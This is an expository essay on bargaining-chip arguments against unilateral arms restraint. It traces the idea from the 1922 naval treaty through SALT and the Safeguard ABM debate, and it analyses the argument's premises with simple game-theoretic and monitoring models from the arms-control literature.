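# Bargaining-chip arguments against unilateral arms restraint

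## What a bargaining chip is and where the idea came from

In early 1971 President Richard Nixon met senior members of Congress in the Oval Office and asked them not to oppose Safeguard, a planned defense against nuclear missiles. He told them that opposing it would undercut his position in the ongoing arms limitation talks with the Soviet Union. This account comes from Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control*, a study of Nixon's secret White House recordings.

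Nixon was making a bargaining-chip argument. People who make this argument say that a state must build a weapon, or at least start to, so that it has something to give up in negotiations, and that it loses this leverage if it holds back without a deal. American officials later made the same case for other nuclear missiles and for chemical weapons, and some people now make it for advanced AI.

A bargaining chip is a weapon or program that a government funds at least partly to trade it for a rival's concession. In most real cases the motives are mixed. Some Pentagon officials, for example, wanted to deploy Safeguard on its merits. Unilateral restraint means forgoing or halting a weapon even though the rival has made no matching commitment. It falls well short of disarmament, since a state that forgoes one missile may keep thousands of others.

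Writers of the period used the term more loosely. Hayes (1974), in *Equality + Bargaining Chips = Arms Race*, called it "a label, not a precise concept" and applied it to developing, deploying or maintaining forces as a resource for negotiations. This covers existing forces as well as new ones. Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his chief foreign policy adviser, opposed withdrawing American troops from Europe, arguing that the Soviet bloc would then lose its incentive to negotiate mutual cuts, and Hayes counted those troops as chips. He also counted research programs that James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, had described as "hedges against the unknown outcome" of the talks. Strictly, a hedge is a program that a government keeps in case talks fail and does not intend to trade. But Schlesinger also called strategic programs "the coin of this particular realm", and a senator reading the budget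 could hardly tell which programs he meant to trade.

### From battleships to SALT

The practice is older than nuclear weapons. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1922, the United States gave up a huge shipbuilding program it had begun during the First World War. In return, Britain accepted a fleet equal to the American one, and Japan accepted one 60 percent as large. A 1937 newspaper editorial headed "How a Bigger Navy May Lead to Peace" credited the result largely to America's ability to "put the most chips on the table"; Wilson (2004), in *bargaining chips*, found the editorial while researching the metaphor. Hayes accepted the conference as a real instance of the strategy but thought nobody had given up much. Congress was unlikely to fund the American ships at close to the wartime rate, Britain mostly scrapped ships that new technology had made obsolete, and Japan's ceiling was well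 above the size of its existing fleet.

Wilson also noticed that ships can serve as chips in two ways. A country with a hundred capital ships, facing one with ten, can offer to scrap ten of its own if the other builds only ten more. Or it can offer to build only ten more if the other builds none, and threaten to add a hundred if the other builds even one. The second offer doesn't require scrapping any existing ships, and it carries weight because the other country can see that the first is able to build more.

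Word historians have traced the phrase back to November 1941. In *Bargaining Chip (1941)*, Bapopik (2004) found it in a column by the journalist Ray Tucker. The chips were American aid, and a memo urged Washington to open talks with London before it had used up its Lend-Lease money or entered the war more formally. Tucker applied the phrase to arms in March 1960, writing that any decline in American deterrent power, "real or fancied", would leave the West without bargaining chips at Geneva (Bapopik, *Bargaining Chip (1960, 1964)*). In *Bargaining Chip*, Pearsons (2002), a former dictionary editor, concluded that the phrase arose in talk about bargaining and took "chip" from gambling, where a player puts chips on the table and may lose them.

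Between Tucker's two columns, American diplomats had settled on a broader doctrine, negotiating from strength. This is the claim that a state gets better agreements when it is ahead or visibly able to get ahead, whether or not it trades any particular weapon. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, gave it its best-known early form. *Counter to Possible Soviet Aggression* (1950), a February report in the Otago Daily Times, quoted him on "creating situations so strong that out of them can be grown agreement". Acheson reasoned, according to a summary Love (1950) wrote for a colleague, that agreements with Moscow were useless unless they registered existing facts. His example was Berlin, where the Soviets violated earlier agreements until the Western airlift took away the advantage of doing so. The State Department's *Editorial Note* reproduces a statement from that June in which he called strength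 the only basis for lasting agreement.

Acheson intended the strength built through rearmament and economic aid to Europe to remain after an agreement and support it. A bargaining chip, by contrast, has value only if its owner is willing to trade it away. Officials later conflated the two ideas, but evidence for one does not necessarily support the other.

The broader doctrine also had doubters. Coral Bell, an Australian scholar of international relations, studied it in her early 1960s book *Negotiation from Strength*. According to Kirkus Reviews, she found that the West's negotiating position in 1960 was "much inferior" to that of 1950. The Soviet Union tested its first hydrogen bomb and its first intercontinental missile in that decade, so the Western position might have weakened under almost any policy. Still, the result is awkward for anyone who expected the West to strengthen its position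 by building up first and negotiating later.

The weapon-by-weapon version became established during SALT, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969. Two months later the State Department advised that taking another step on Safeguard would "somewhat" enhance American bargaining power. Nixon and Kissinger wanted to use the program to get limits on the growing Soviet missile force. By the time the talks produced agreements, officials were using the phrase themselves. The American briefing notes in *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972) include the admission that a four-site version of Safeguard tended to win support only as a "bargaining chip". In December 1982, a writer with experience of the negotiations recalled in The Christian Science Monitor's *The bargaining chip theory* that supporters had at some point called virtually every strategic weapon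 program of the SALT decade a bargaining chip.

### What each side wanted, and with which weapons

Two nuclear rivals can want arms limits without trusting each other. Suppose each side's missiles can destroy the other's on the ground. In a crisis, each side then has a reason to fire first, because the missiles it holds back may not survive. A missile defense can make this worse, since one too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles left after a first strike. Both sides are safer if they limit the weapons that give them a reason to fire first.

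In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) calls this motive "stability" and identifies two others. Some people support arms control as a step toward disarmament. Others seek advantage, meaning terms that bind the rival more tightly than their own side. Officials with different motives can support the same treaty. According to Maurer, this is how the Nixon administration arrived at one.

Cost and domestic politics also mattered. President Lyndon Johnson, who first pressed Moscow for talks, wanted to avoid an expensive race in missile defenses during the Vietnam War. He also feared that conservatives would punish him if he limited American defenses unilaterally. This fear gave him a reason, unrelated to leverage over Moscow, to prefer a deal to unilateral restraint. The Soviets were happy to close off a technological race that they were sure to lose, according to the Foreign Policy Research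 Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War*. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, puts more weight on worries that the two governments shared, such as the spread of nuclear weapons to other states and growing restlessness among their allies.

The talks dealt with a small family of weapons:

- An ICBM, or intercontinental ballistic missile, is a land-based missile with a range above 5,500 kilometers. A rocket lofts the warhead into space and it falls toward its target. Submarines carry a similar weapon, the submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM).
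- MIRVs, or multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, are several warheads on one missile that can each strike a different target. Some missiles carried eight or ten.
- An ABM, or anti-ballistic missile, is a defense meant to shoot down incoming missiles or warheads. Safeguard was an ABM system, and the Soviet Union had a limited one around Moscow.
- Cruise missiles fly like small pilotless aircraft. The sea-launched kind are SLCMs and the ground-launched kind GLCMs.

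An attacker can overwhelm a missile defense by sending more warheads than the defense has interceptors, so one side's ABMs give the other side a reason to add warheads by deploying MIRVs. MIRVs also made it harder for each side to verify that the other was keeping an agreement. SALT I relied on what each country could observe for itself, chiefly by satellite. Hayes noted that these methods could detect the testing of new warheads but not a change in the number that a deployed missile carried.

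### Treaties, money and dates

In the United States the president negotiates. An official delegation held the formal SALT sessions alternately in Helsinki and Vienna, while Kissinger bargained privately with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, without telling the delegation. A treaty then needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, so *Two Cheers for SALT II*, in Dissent, describes the Senate as the third side in the bargaining. A president can also conclude an executive agreement, which does not need that majority. In 1972 Nixon brought home a treaty of unlimited duration on ABMs and a five-year executive agreement that froze certain offensive forces.

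A signed arms treaty may never be ratified. According to the State Department's historians, President Jimmy Carter signed the SALT II treaty in June 1979 and recalled it from the Senate after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. The United States and the Soviet Union still observed its limits by mutual consent until 1986.

Congress also controls the process through money. The government may spend only what Congress appropriates, and a large weapon needs funds year after year, so a president who hopes to trade a program away must first persuade legislators to pay for it. These votes could be close. In August 1970 the Senate voted 52 to 47 against striking $322.2 million for additional Safeguard sites from a defense bill, according to Voteview's record of the 91st Congress.

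The bargaining-chip argument concerns a foreign rival, but its audience is largely at home, among people who cannot see the private talks. A writer in The Christian Science Monitor thought the label was the surest sign that a weapon was in trouble, and cited two former chief SALT negotiators, Gerard Smith and Paul Warnke, for the view that weapons necessary for security need no such rationale. That is a good reason for suspicion, but a program with little military value could still be worth starting if a rival would make large enough concessions to stop it.

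The table lists the main weapons and agreements in order.

| Date | Weapon or agreement | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Glassboro summit | Johnson and the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, discuss limits on strategic arms |
| 1969 | Safeguard | The Nixon administration proposes an ABM system with about a dozen sites; SALT opens |
| 1970 | MIRVs | The United States begins to deploy ICBMs with several warheads |
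| 1972 | SALT I | The ABM Treaty allows two ABM sites per side; the Interim Agreement freezes ICBM and SLBM launchers |
| June 1979 | SALT II | Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sign a treaty on long-range missiles and bombers |
| December 1979 | Pershing II and GLCMs | NATO decides to deploy both missiles in Europe and offers talks on them |
| 1982 | MX | The Reagan administration seeks production money for a ten-warhead ICBM; START, the successor to SALT, opens |
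| 1983 | Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) | President Ronald Reagan announces research into a shield against missiles |
| 1984 | SLCMs | The US Navy begins to deploy nuclear-armed cruise missiles |
| 1985 | Binary chemical weapons | Congress approves money, with conditions, for shells and bombs that mix two chemicals into nerve agent in flight |
| 1987 | INF Treaty | The two sides agree to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers |
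| 1991 | START I | The two sides agree to reduce their long-range nuclear forces |
| 1993 | START II and the Chemical Weapons Convention | Governments sign both in January; START II never enters into force |

### The case for restraint

Opponents of bargaining chips believe that a rival who sees a new weapon may build the same weapon, or a counter to it, instead of making a concession. Critics of Safeguard, for example, feared that missile defenses would create pressure for more missiles and warheads to get through them, according to the National Security Archive.

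Hayes tried to show that the problem is built into the negotiation. Suppose two sides start out roughly equal and insist on staying so. If one brings a chip, the other cannot trade a real program for it without falling behind, so it prepares a chip of its own. The negotiators then spend their time cancelling one chip against another, existing forces stay at the same level, and any chip that the agreement leaves out goes into service. Meanwhile, each government has to push its programs forward, because the other side will not give up anything for a chip that looks unwanted.

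The opponents also believe that restraint by one side can encourage restraint by the other. Senator Clifford Case suggested picking one item that posed no vital risk, announcing "we are going to do this now", and then continuing step by step. Hayes developed this into a bargaining strategy. The United States might publish a schedule for withdrawing some of its nuclear forces or troops from Europe, or retire the B-52 bomber without replacing it, and publicly challenge the Soviet Union to match the step. He stressed that this was not unilateral disarmament, and he thought the risk quite low.

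Hayes also described no case in which a rival had responded to such a step. Several of his candidates were forces he considered outdated, and a rival who would concede nothing for an obsolete bomber in negotiations may not respond much when its owner retires it without asking for anything in return.

The skeptics had a stronger argument when they pointed to what had happened to the chips themselves. The Christian Science Monitor's writer said that the weapons that went into the SALT years as bargaining chips had all ended up in the arsenal, except missile defense. He conceded that many people saw this exception as support for the theory. But he was struck that the only chip the United States had ever traded away was one that Congress and the public had strongly resisted paying for.

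## The argument premise by premise

The ABM Treaty can count both for the bargaining-chip argument and against it, because the argument combines several claims, and a single case can support one of them while casting doubt on another. Taken apart, the argument has five premises:

1. The rival will not limit its own weapons unless it gets something in return.
2. The new program gives the rival a reason to offer limits.
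3. The rival will act on that reason by making a concession, and not by building the same weapon or a counter to it.
4. The builder will really give the weapon up if the rival concedes.
5. The two sides can write the trade down in terms that each can check.

If all five premises hold, a state that holds back without a deal gives up leverage. But if the rival would have limited itself anyway, the builder has spent money on a weapon to win a concession it could have had without one. If the rival matches the weapon, the builder won't give it up, or neither side can verify the trade, the builder has spent the money and gets no agreement.

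### Where each premise is weakest

In *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip?*, Cooper (2025), a former director of strategic arms control policy at the Pentagon, defends the claim that rivals won't make concessions without getting something in return. For more than a decade, he writes, Washington asked Russia and China for nuclear limits while mostly replacing its old weapons with similar numbers of new ones, and both countries kept expanding their arsenals. He concludes that neither has a good reason to negotiate while the United States stays out of the race. He also expects both to bargain stubbornly if they do negotiate, because Russia thinks its advantage will last and China sees its weakness as temporary.

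This is fair evidence that American restraint did not produce restraint in return, but much weaker evidence that American building would have. Safeguard raises the opposite doubt. *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* (Woolf, 2020) suggests that Soviet leaders might have sought limits even if the United States had never gone ahead with the system. They may have had their own worries about the cost and feasibility of missile defenses. The dispute over binary chemical weapons was similarly about whether Moscow would accept a ban while the United States was making no new chemical weapons.

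A rival that wants something in return may still not care about the particular program on offer. It has to fear the weapon and believe it will be deployed. Marshall Billingslea, President Donald Trump's arms control envoy, did not address this when he said in May 2020 that the United States knew how to "spend the adversary into oblivion". Woolf replied that a rival cannot tell from the size of the American economy whether voters would support the spending, or whether the military would choose to put extra money into nuclear weapons. The MX missile is a good test of this premise because Congress had doubts about it from the start. Pershing II is also a good test, since that weapon was deployed. Soviet negotiators walked out when deployment began in late 1983 and returned in 1985.

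A frightened rival can also respond by building more weapons, which Woolf thinks the usual argument overlooks. The Soviet Union often expanded some forces while agreeing to limit others. Multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs) are the hardest case for anyone who expects a concession, because the Soviet Union responded to American MIRVs with its own.

Whether the builder will go through with the trade depends on its own politics as much as on the rival. The Strategic Defense Initiative is the hardest case for the premise that it will, since Reagan refused to trade the program. The MX missile is another hard case, because Reagan's officials defended it as a bargaining chip but Woolf found no evidence that they planned to cancel it. Sea-launched cruise missiles raise the problem of verification. Two governments might agree on a limit in principle and still have no acceptable way to count the weapons.

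A treaty that follows a build-up does not show that all five premises held. Woolf observed that people who credit the spending tend to start from a successful negotiation and look back for money spent some years earlier. Nobody can rerun the talks without the weapon to see whether they would still have succeeded. Cooper believes build-ups helped produce the ABM, INF and START treaties, but he too grants that assessing causality is complicated.

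### Chips, deadlines, hedges and races

Governments build weapons during negotiations for several reasons, and these programs can look the same from outside. The programs differ in what the government intends to do when its rival responds.

| Policy | If the rival concedes | If the rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining chip | The builder gives up or limits the weapon | The builder keeps the program going, at least for a time |
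| Conditional build-up | The builder cancels or postpones deployment | The builder deploys on the announced date |
| Hedge | The builder keeps the program in reserve | The builder expands the program if it needs to |
| Race to win | The builder keeps building | The builder keeps building |

A conditional build-up is an announced plan to deploy a weapon by a set date unless the two sides reach an agreement first. Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*, an essay from the debate over the MX missile, gives an example. The United States would begin deploying the MX in 1986, but would postpone deployment if the Soviet Union first agreed to a schedule for destroying its SS-18s, the heavy ICBMs that most worried American planners, over the following three years. The rival therefore knows what it must concede and by when, whereas an ordinary bargaining chip often comes without stated terms or a deadline.

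Once the deadline passes, the builder has to deploy or admit that it was bluffing, even if the talks are going well. The deadline also gives the rival's negotiators a reason to wait and see whether the builder's parliament or allies lose their nerve.

Cooper distinguishes three of these policies in his recommendations for the United States. He wants a limited build-up for leverage, beginning with 25 to 50 more warheads on existing missiles once New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range forces, ran out in February 2026. As hedges, he adds preparations that the United States would use only if Russia tried to break away from rough equality or China approached it without slowing down. He rejects a race for superiority, which he thinks would make an agreement almost impossible. His proposed treaty would set equal limits at or below existing American levels, so the United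 States would in fact be offering to give up the extra warheads. But he also wants them to offset Russian and Chinese advantages in shorter-range weapons and to allow for uncertainty about the size of the two arsenals. The United States would therefore lose something in a trade that left those problems in place, and Russia and China would know that.

Nearly every chip has the same difficulty, because officials have to present the weapon as vital to frighten the rival and get money from a legislature, but they have to be willing to drop it to make a deal. Woolf noticed that people who credit Safeguard with the ABM Treaty give two conflicting reasons. Some say the program showed America's commitment to missile defense, and others say it was an expendable chip.

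The argument can avoid this problem in a narrow set of cases, when a weapon is worth having while the rival is armed but not otherwise. Its owner can then honestly say that it needs the weapon now and will scrap it after a deal. Whether a weapon meets this condition depends on how its owner ranks the possible outcomes, and a small game-theoretic model makes the conditions exact.

### A game with numbers

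Thomas Schelling, an economist and one of the founders of arms control theory, encouraged this way of thinking in "A Framework for the Evaluation of Arms-Control Proposals", published in Daedalus in 1975. He began with each side's preferences about having a weapon and about the other side having it. If each of two countries either has the weapon or doesn't, there are four possible outcomes, and the prospects for a deal depend on how each country ranks them.

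Suppose countries A and B each decide whether to build a weapon. The first number in each cell of the table is the outcome's value to A, and the second is its value to B. The numbers are illustrative.

| | B does not build | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not build** | 2, 1 | −2, 2 |
| **A builds** | 1, −2 | −3, −1 |

A would rather not build, whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 2 by holding back and 1 by building. If B builds, A gets −2 by holding back and −3 by building. B would rather build, whatever A does, since it gets 2 instead of 1 if A holds back and −1 instead of −2 if A builds. So A holds back, B builds, and A ends up with −2. Advocates of bargaining chips fear this outcome, in which A's restraint has earned it nothing.

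Suppose A announces that it will build if B does, and B thinks A will carry out this threat with probability *p*. If B builds, its expected payoff is −1 × *p* + 2 × (1 − *p*) = 2 − 3*p*. If B holds back, its payoff is 1. B therefore holds back only when *p* is above 1/3.

But building in reply would take A from −2 to −3, so A has no wish to carry out the threat. If B understands this, it will put *p* near zero. The advocate therefore has a good argument for starting the program early, because signed contracts and a working production line make it more likely that A will finish the weapon, even if A would have preferred never to begin.

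Suppose instead that A and B have already built their weapons, which leaves A at −3 and B at −1. A offers to scrap its weapon if B scraps its own first. B thinks that A will keep its word with probability *q*. If B disarms, its expected payoff is 1 × *q* − 2 × (1 − *q*), or 3*q* − 2. If B keeps its weapon, it gets −1, so it disarms only when *q* is above 1/3. This time A has an incentive to keep its promise, because once B has disarmed, A gets 2 by scrapping its weapon and only 1 by keeping it.

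The sum depends on A keeping its weapon for as long as B does. But A would be better off scrapping it even if B did nothing, since −2 is better than −3. This makes A willing to trade the weapon away, but it also makes the weapon hard to keep until a deal is made. If B can see this, it may simply wait for A to scrap the weapon.

A can lose the trade by choosing a weapon it likes more. If A's payoff for having the weapon alone rises from 1 to 3 and everything else stays the same, then once B disarms, A gets 3 by keeping the weapon and 2 by scrapping it, so it keeps it. B can work this out, so it puts *q* at zero and refuses to disarm, even though both countries would still prefer a world with no weapons (2 and 1) to one in which both have them (−3 and −1). A weapon may well become more valuable to its owner during development, as it works better than expected or gains supporters at home.

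The trade is safest if A's payoff for having the weapon alone goes back to 1 and its payoff when both sides build rises from −3 to −1. A would then build if B built, because −1 is better than −2, and scrap its weapon if B scrapped its own, because 2 is better than 1. B no longer has to guess how A will respond, and can expect −1 if it arms and 1 if it doesn't. A's threat and its promise are both believable because the weapon is useful to A against an armed B and a burden otherwise.

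In the version where A prefers to be the only side with the weapon, verification might still make a treaty work if it let B quickly discover that A had kept the weapon and then rearm. A would then be choosing between a lasting payoff of 2 and a brief payoff of 3 followed by something much worse. The table doesn't show how quickly B would find out or how much each side knows about the other's payoffs.

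### Races that reveal who can keep going

In real negotiations, neither government knows the other's payoffs for certain. Kydd (2000), in *Arms races and arms control*, built a model around one kind of uncertainty. Social scientists had three main theories of arms races. One treats a race as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from mutual restraint but each is tempted to arm. In the spiral model, each side's precautions frighten the other. In the deterrence model, which hawks tend to favor, the race starts from a real dispute. Game theorists had given this last model the least attention.

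Kydd assumed that two states have conflicting interests and that at least one of them may be unable to sustain higher military spending. In his model, arms races arise when neither state is sure which of them can keep up the spending. He drew two conclusions that support common criticisms of arms control. The first is that arms control is hard to achieve when a dispute involves the kind of uncertainty that could lead to war. The second is that arms races don't necessarily make war more likely, and may make it less likely by reducing uncertainty about relative power.

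If a build-up shows a rival that it can't keep up, the rival may settle, and the builder will have gained from the race. This supports the hawkish case for negotiating from strength more than it supports bargaining chips. A state shows its stamina by spending heavily for a long time, and a small program started in order to be cancelled reveals little about what the state can afford. A rival that gives up from exhaustion may also do so whether or not anyone offers to trade a weapon.

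### Bargaining by example

States can also influence each other without making a formal offer. George Downs and David Rocke called this tacit bargaining and studied it in an article, *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, then expanded on it in a book. A state bargains tacitly when it uses its behavior, instead of diplomatic exchanges, to influence a rival's choices, and the result it wants needs some voluntary cooperation from both sides. For instance, a country at war might refrain from using chemical weapons in the hope that its enemy will do the same.

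The article mentions an arms control proposal of this kind that the physicist Richard Garwin made in 1985. The United States would build 400 small single-warhead missiles and temporarily halve its forces by sending half of its submarines to the Antarctic, mothballing half of its bombers and piling 20 meters of earth over half of its Minuteman silos. It would then invite the Soviet Union to follow within six weeks, and make the cuts permanent if the Soviets did. This is close to a conditional build-up in reverse, because the deadline is attached to restraint and the forces return if the rival refuses.

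Downs and Rocke simulated two states that were already arming at the rate each thought best for itself. One state had to choose a strategy without knowing whether its rival would copy its last move, answer a cooperative gesture with a smaller one, or keep building regardless. They calculated the results of seven strategies against each of these three policies, then worked out which strategy was best for every combination of probabilities the state might assign to them. A state's best strategy therefore depends on what it believes about its rival, which is what hawks and doves disagree about.

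The simulation also allowed for misperception. Downs and Rocke assumed some bias in how states see each other's moves and judged that anything less would be "historically naive". With a larger bias, tacit bargaining became almost impossible. This is a problem for the case for unilateral restraint, since a rival may miss a concession or dismiss it as a trick. Bargaining chips have a similar weakness. A rival that sees a new missile factory has to decide whether the owner means to trade the missiles away or win an arms race with them, and a biased rival will tend to assume that the owner wants to win the race.

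Their definition of an arms race also helps explain the game. A race requires only that each side prefer mutual escalation to reducing its forces alone. In the first version of the game, A does not have this preference. It would rather disarm alone than have both sides stay armed, which is why B can simply wait.

Schelling later grew pessimistic about the arms control process. In the winter of 1985/86, he complained that it often seemed to be "the arms negotiations that are driving the arms race", according to Arms Control Wonk's *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (2013). He objected to matching enemy weapons whether or not they were useful. He wanted negotiators to consider what kind of weapon they were dealing with, and to favor reliable retaliatory forces that could neither destroy the other side's forces in a first strike nor be destroyed by one. A bargaining chip need not meet this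 standard. A missile that threatens a first strike may be an excellent chip because the rival badly wants it gone, but it may also be very dangerous to keep if the talks fail.

### Why a deal may fail even when both sides want it

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring problems explain why two states rarely agree to forgo weapons, even when they could reach the same settlement without paying for them. In their model, one state may arm in secret. The other watches for signs of this and can respond with sanctions, an attack or weapons of its own. In a deal, the first state promises not to arm, and the second gives it better terms on whatever they are disputing. Their appendix extends the model to two states that can both arm, and the main results still hold.

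Consider first a deal without inspections, which the second state monitors with satellites and spies. Such a deal is possible when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. A round of secret arming costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. Success leaves the cheater better off by *G* than it would be after getting caught and punished. On the left, *S* is what the two sides save by having a deal, so it is the most the second state can offer as a reward for honesty. The cheater loses this reward if the new weapon appears, or if the attempt fails and the other side detects it, which happens with probability τ. δ, slightly below 1, makes future gains count a little less than present ones.

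If we ignore δ and use invented values of 0.2 for *k*, 0.1 for λ, 10 for *G* and 2 for *S*, the temptation is 0.8, and the deal holds if the chance of detection is at least one in three. If the new weapon were worth only 5 to the cheater, a chance of about 6 percent would be enough. States can therefore limit minor weapons with fairly poor intelligence, but they need very good intelligence to limit weapons that would shift the balance of power.

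Inspections make cheating easier to detect. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, the two sides could always make a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. But an inspector who visits a missile factory may also learn about other missiles, or about how to attack the factory. A deal therefore needs enough openness to expose cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned, and sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions.

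The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s fit this well. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers were enough to check that countries kept to the limits. Aircraft limits were harder to check, because factories that made civilian planes could switch to bombers. Monitoring limits on air and land forces would have required inspections, and Britain resisted these partly because it didn't want other countries to see how low its military stocks had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

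For the Cold War, Coe and Vaynman compare SALT I with a failed American proposal of 1964 to freeze strategic forces. The two plans were similar, but satellite surveillance had improved in between, so both sides could now verify a freeze. This would explain the 1972 agreements without reference to Safeguard. Safeguard could still have played a role, since better satellites made a deal possible but didn't settle what each side would have to give up for it.

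Iraq in the 1990s is a harder case for the view that talks usually need more pressure. The United States had overwhelming military superiority and backed its demands with sanctions and air strikes. Iraq suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. Its leaders feared that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, which Washington was in fact trying to do. Inspectors wanted access to his palaces and to the office that hid the weapons programs, which was also responsible for his personal security. American pressure had made it more dangerous for Iraq to open up.

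Coe and Vaynman treat domestic opposition to arms control as largely a product of this monitoring problem, which is more than their evidence supports. Some politicians want to be ahead of a rival and would oppose equal limits even if they could check them perfectly. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state seeking superiority should still prefer to get it cheaply through a deal. That is true, but the rival would have to agree to stay behind.

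Still, the model considers whether each side can monitor the other, which arguments about leverage tend to miss. A new weapon can give the rival more reason to want an agreement by making failed talks worse for it, but the weapon doesn't help either side see what the other is doing. A government that wanted a chip it could trade would pick something large, slow to build and visible from space, such as a battleship or a missile silo. Sea-launched cruise missiles were harder to monitor because they were small enough to fit in a torpedo tube.

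## The Safeguard missile defense and the ABM Treaty

Satellites could see Safeguard's large radars and fixed launchers, so monitoring was not the main difficulty in trading it away. The dispute is whether the United States needed Safeguard to get a treaty. Its strongest supporters hold that Moscow would not accept limits on missile defenses until it faced an American program of the same kind. Their main evidence is that the Soviet Union turned down talks on such limits in 1967, the United States then began to build a missile defense, and the two countries signed the ABM Treaty after that, in 1972.

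### The refusal at Glassboro

In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union began to deploy Galosh, a missile defense around Moscow. The United States was still developing its own when Johnson met Kosygin at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. Johnson said he had held back full ABM development to leave room for talks, and asked when and where his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, could meet Soviet officials. Moscow had earlier indicated it was willing to talk but had not followed up.

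Kosygin never named a date, according to Benjamin Read's summary in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*. He said that offensive weapons caused far more of the world's tension than defenses did, and that the Vietnam War and the Middle East had to come first. *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021) quotes his reply to McNamara that a missile defense is meant to save lives, even if it costs more than an offensive system. But Kosygin also told McNamara that he would agree if they considered the whole arms race, offensive and defensive, and McNamara answered that this was what he had in mind.

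The Soviet refusal at Glassboro was less firm than usually described, and it was also a first reaction. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) describes the meeting as the first time the United States had presented Soviet leaders with the case for limiting missile defenses.

Cooper treats the meeting as an outright rejection and attributes it to the state of the arms race. The Soviet Union was behind in offensive missiles but catching up, and it seemed to be ahead in missile defense. A freeze on both would have made its inferiority in offensive missiles permanent and taken away its lead in defense. Cooper quotes *The Double Game*, James Cameron's 2018 history of the American program, on Johnson's hope of preserving American nuclear dominance.

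By 1972 the United States had lost its nuclear superiority over the Soviet Union and the two countries were roughly equal, according to the Carnegie Endowment's (2018) summary of Cameron's book. The Soviets may have become more willing to accept limits because they had caught up, regardless of what the Americans were building. This possibility weakens the case for Safeguard as a bargaining chip.

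Some Soviet officials also seem to have favored a deal before Washington announced any deployment. In August 1967 Dobrynin told the American ambassador in Moscow, Llewellyn Thompson, that diplomats found it hard to answer opponents' technical arguments against an agreement. Thompson took these opponents to be the Soviet military. In a letter now in the National Security Archive, he reported signs of a long debate within the Soviet government. Dobrynin had an interest in making his government look open to persuasion, so his hint is only modest evidence.

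### Sentinel, Safeguard and the Senate

Under pressure from the Joint Chiefs of Staff and hawks in Congress, McNamara announced an American missile defense system, Sentinel, on 18 September 1967. He presented it as a light defense of cities against the few missiles that China might soon have, but he spent much of the speech explaining why missile defenses were destabilizing. Raymond Garthoff, executive secretary of the American SALT delegation, suggested in *Salt I* (1978) that Johnson had overestimated support for missile defense in Congress.

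By 1968 the American and Soviet governments were planning arms talks and had agreed on some of their aims. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that summer delayed the talks. Moscow had therefore agreed to negotiate before Safeguard existed, although Sentinel may have influenced its decision.

Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard in March 1969. The new plan had 12 sites instead of 17 and would first protect Minuteman missiles, the main American ICBMs, in North Dakota and Montana. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, told senators that Sentinel had been "potentially provocative" because Moscow could have seen it as the start of a full defense of American cities. The administration was thus playing down city defense, the feature that would have worried Moscow most, though it still planned wider coverage in a later phase.

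*America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of the defense official Paul Nitze, describes Safeguard's main purpose as leverage in the coming talks. Nitze lobbied Congress for the system alongside Acheson, who had popularized the idea of negotiating from strength two decades earlier. In August 1969 the Senate split evenly on an amendment that would have denied money for Safeguard while allowing research on new missile defenses. Vice President Spiro Agnew's tie-breaking vote saved the program.

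When senators tried again in 1970, the administration argued that it needed Safeguard as a bargaining chip. But that January, Kissinger's aide Laurence Lynn had warned him that critics could accuse the White House of "proceeding with a virtually worthless system", because Pentagon analysts thought an all-out attack would overwhelm it. In April, officials at Bell Laboratories, the chief contractor, revealed their own misgivings, including that the system's radars could not tell warheads from decoys. In *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago*, a collection of declassified documents, Burr (2000) concludes that Kissinger wanted the spending to continue even if the program was flawed, partly to strengthen his negotiating position with Moscow.

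### An offer that Moscow accepted

In April 1970 the American delegation offered a plan that would limit each side to defending its capital. Kissinger apparently expected the Soviets to reject it. A rejection would have strengthened the administration's request to Congress for more Safeguard sites, according to Burr's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (2001).

Instead, the Soviet delegation showed interest. Laird worried that the news would leak and have a "serious impact on the Safeguard debate in Congress". Moscow strongly reaffirmed its position in August, the same month the Senate voted to keep the money for additional sites.

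The plan suited the Soviets, who could keep Galosh, while Congress showed little interest in paying for a defense of Washington. Still, the Soviets were now ready to accept tight limits on missile defense, and the administration had Safeguard, which it had told Congress it needed to get such limits.

Nixon and Kissinger spent the next two years trying to get better terms. In March 1971 Nixon worried that Safeguard's supporters in Congress would turn against the talks if an agreement threatened work on the sites. He had the delegation propose four sites for the United States and one for the Soviet Union, to match his budget requests. The Soviet delegates thought this was absurd and asked why the Americans had abandoned the earlier plan. The Americans then reduced their demand to three sites, and later to two.

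That August, Kissinger admitted to Harold Brown, a member of the delegation, that he had "no military rationale for the missile sites". He said he insisted on them anyway because the administration had asked Congress to fund them and because they would pressure the Soviets to negotiate.

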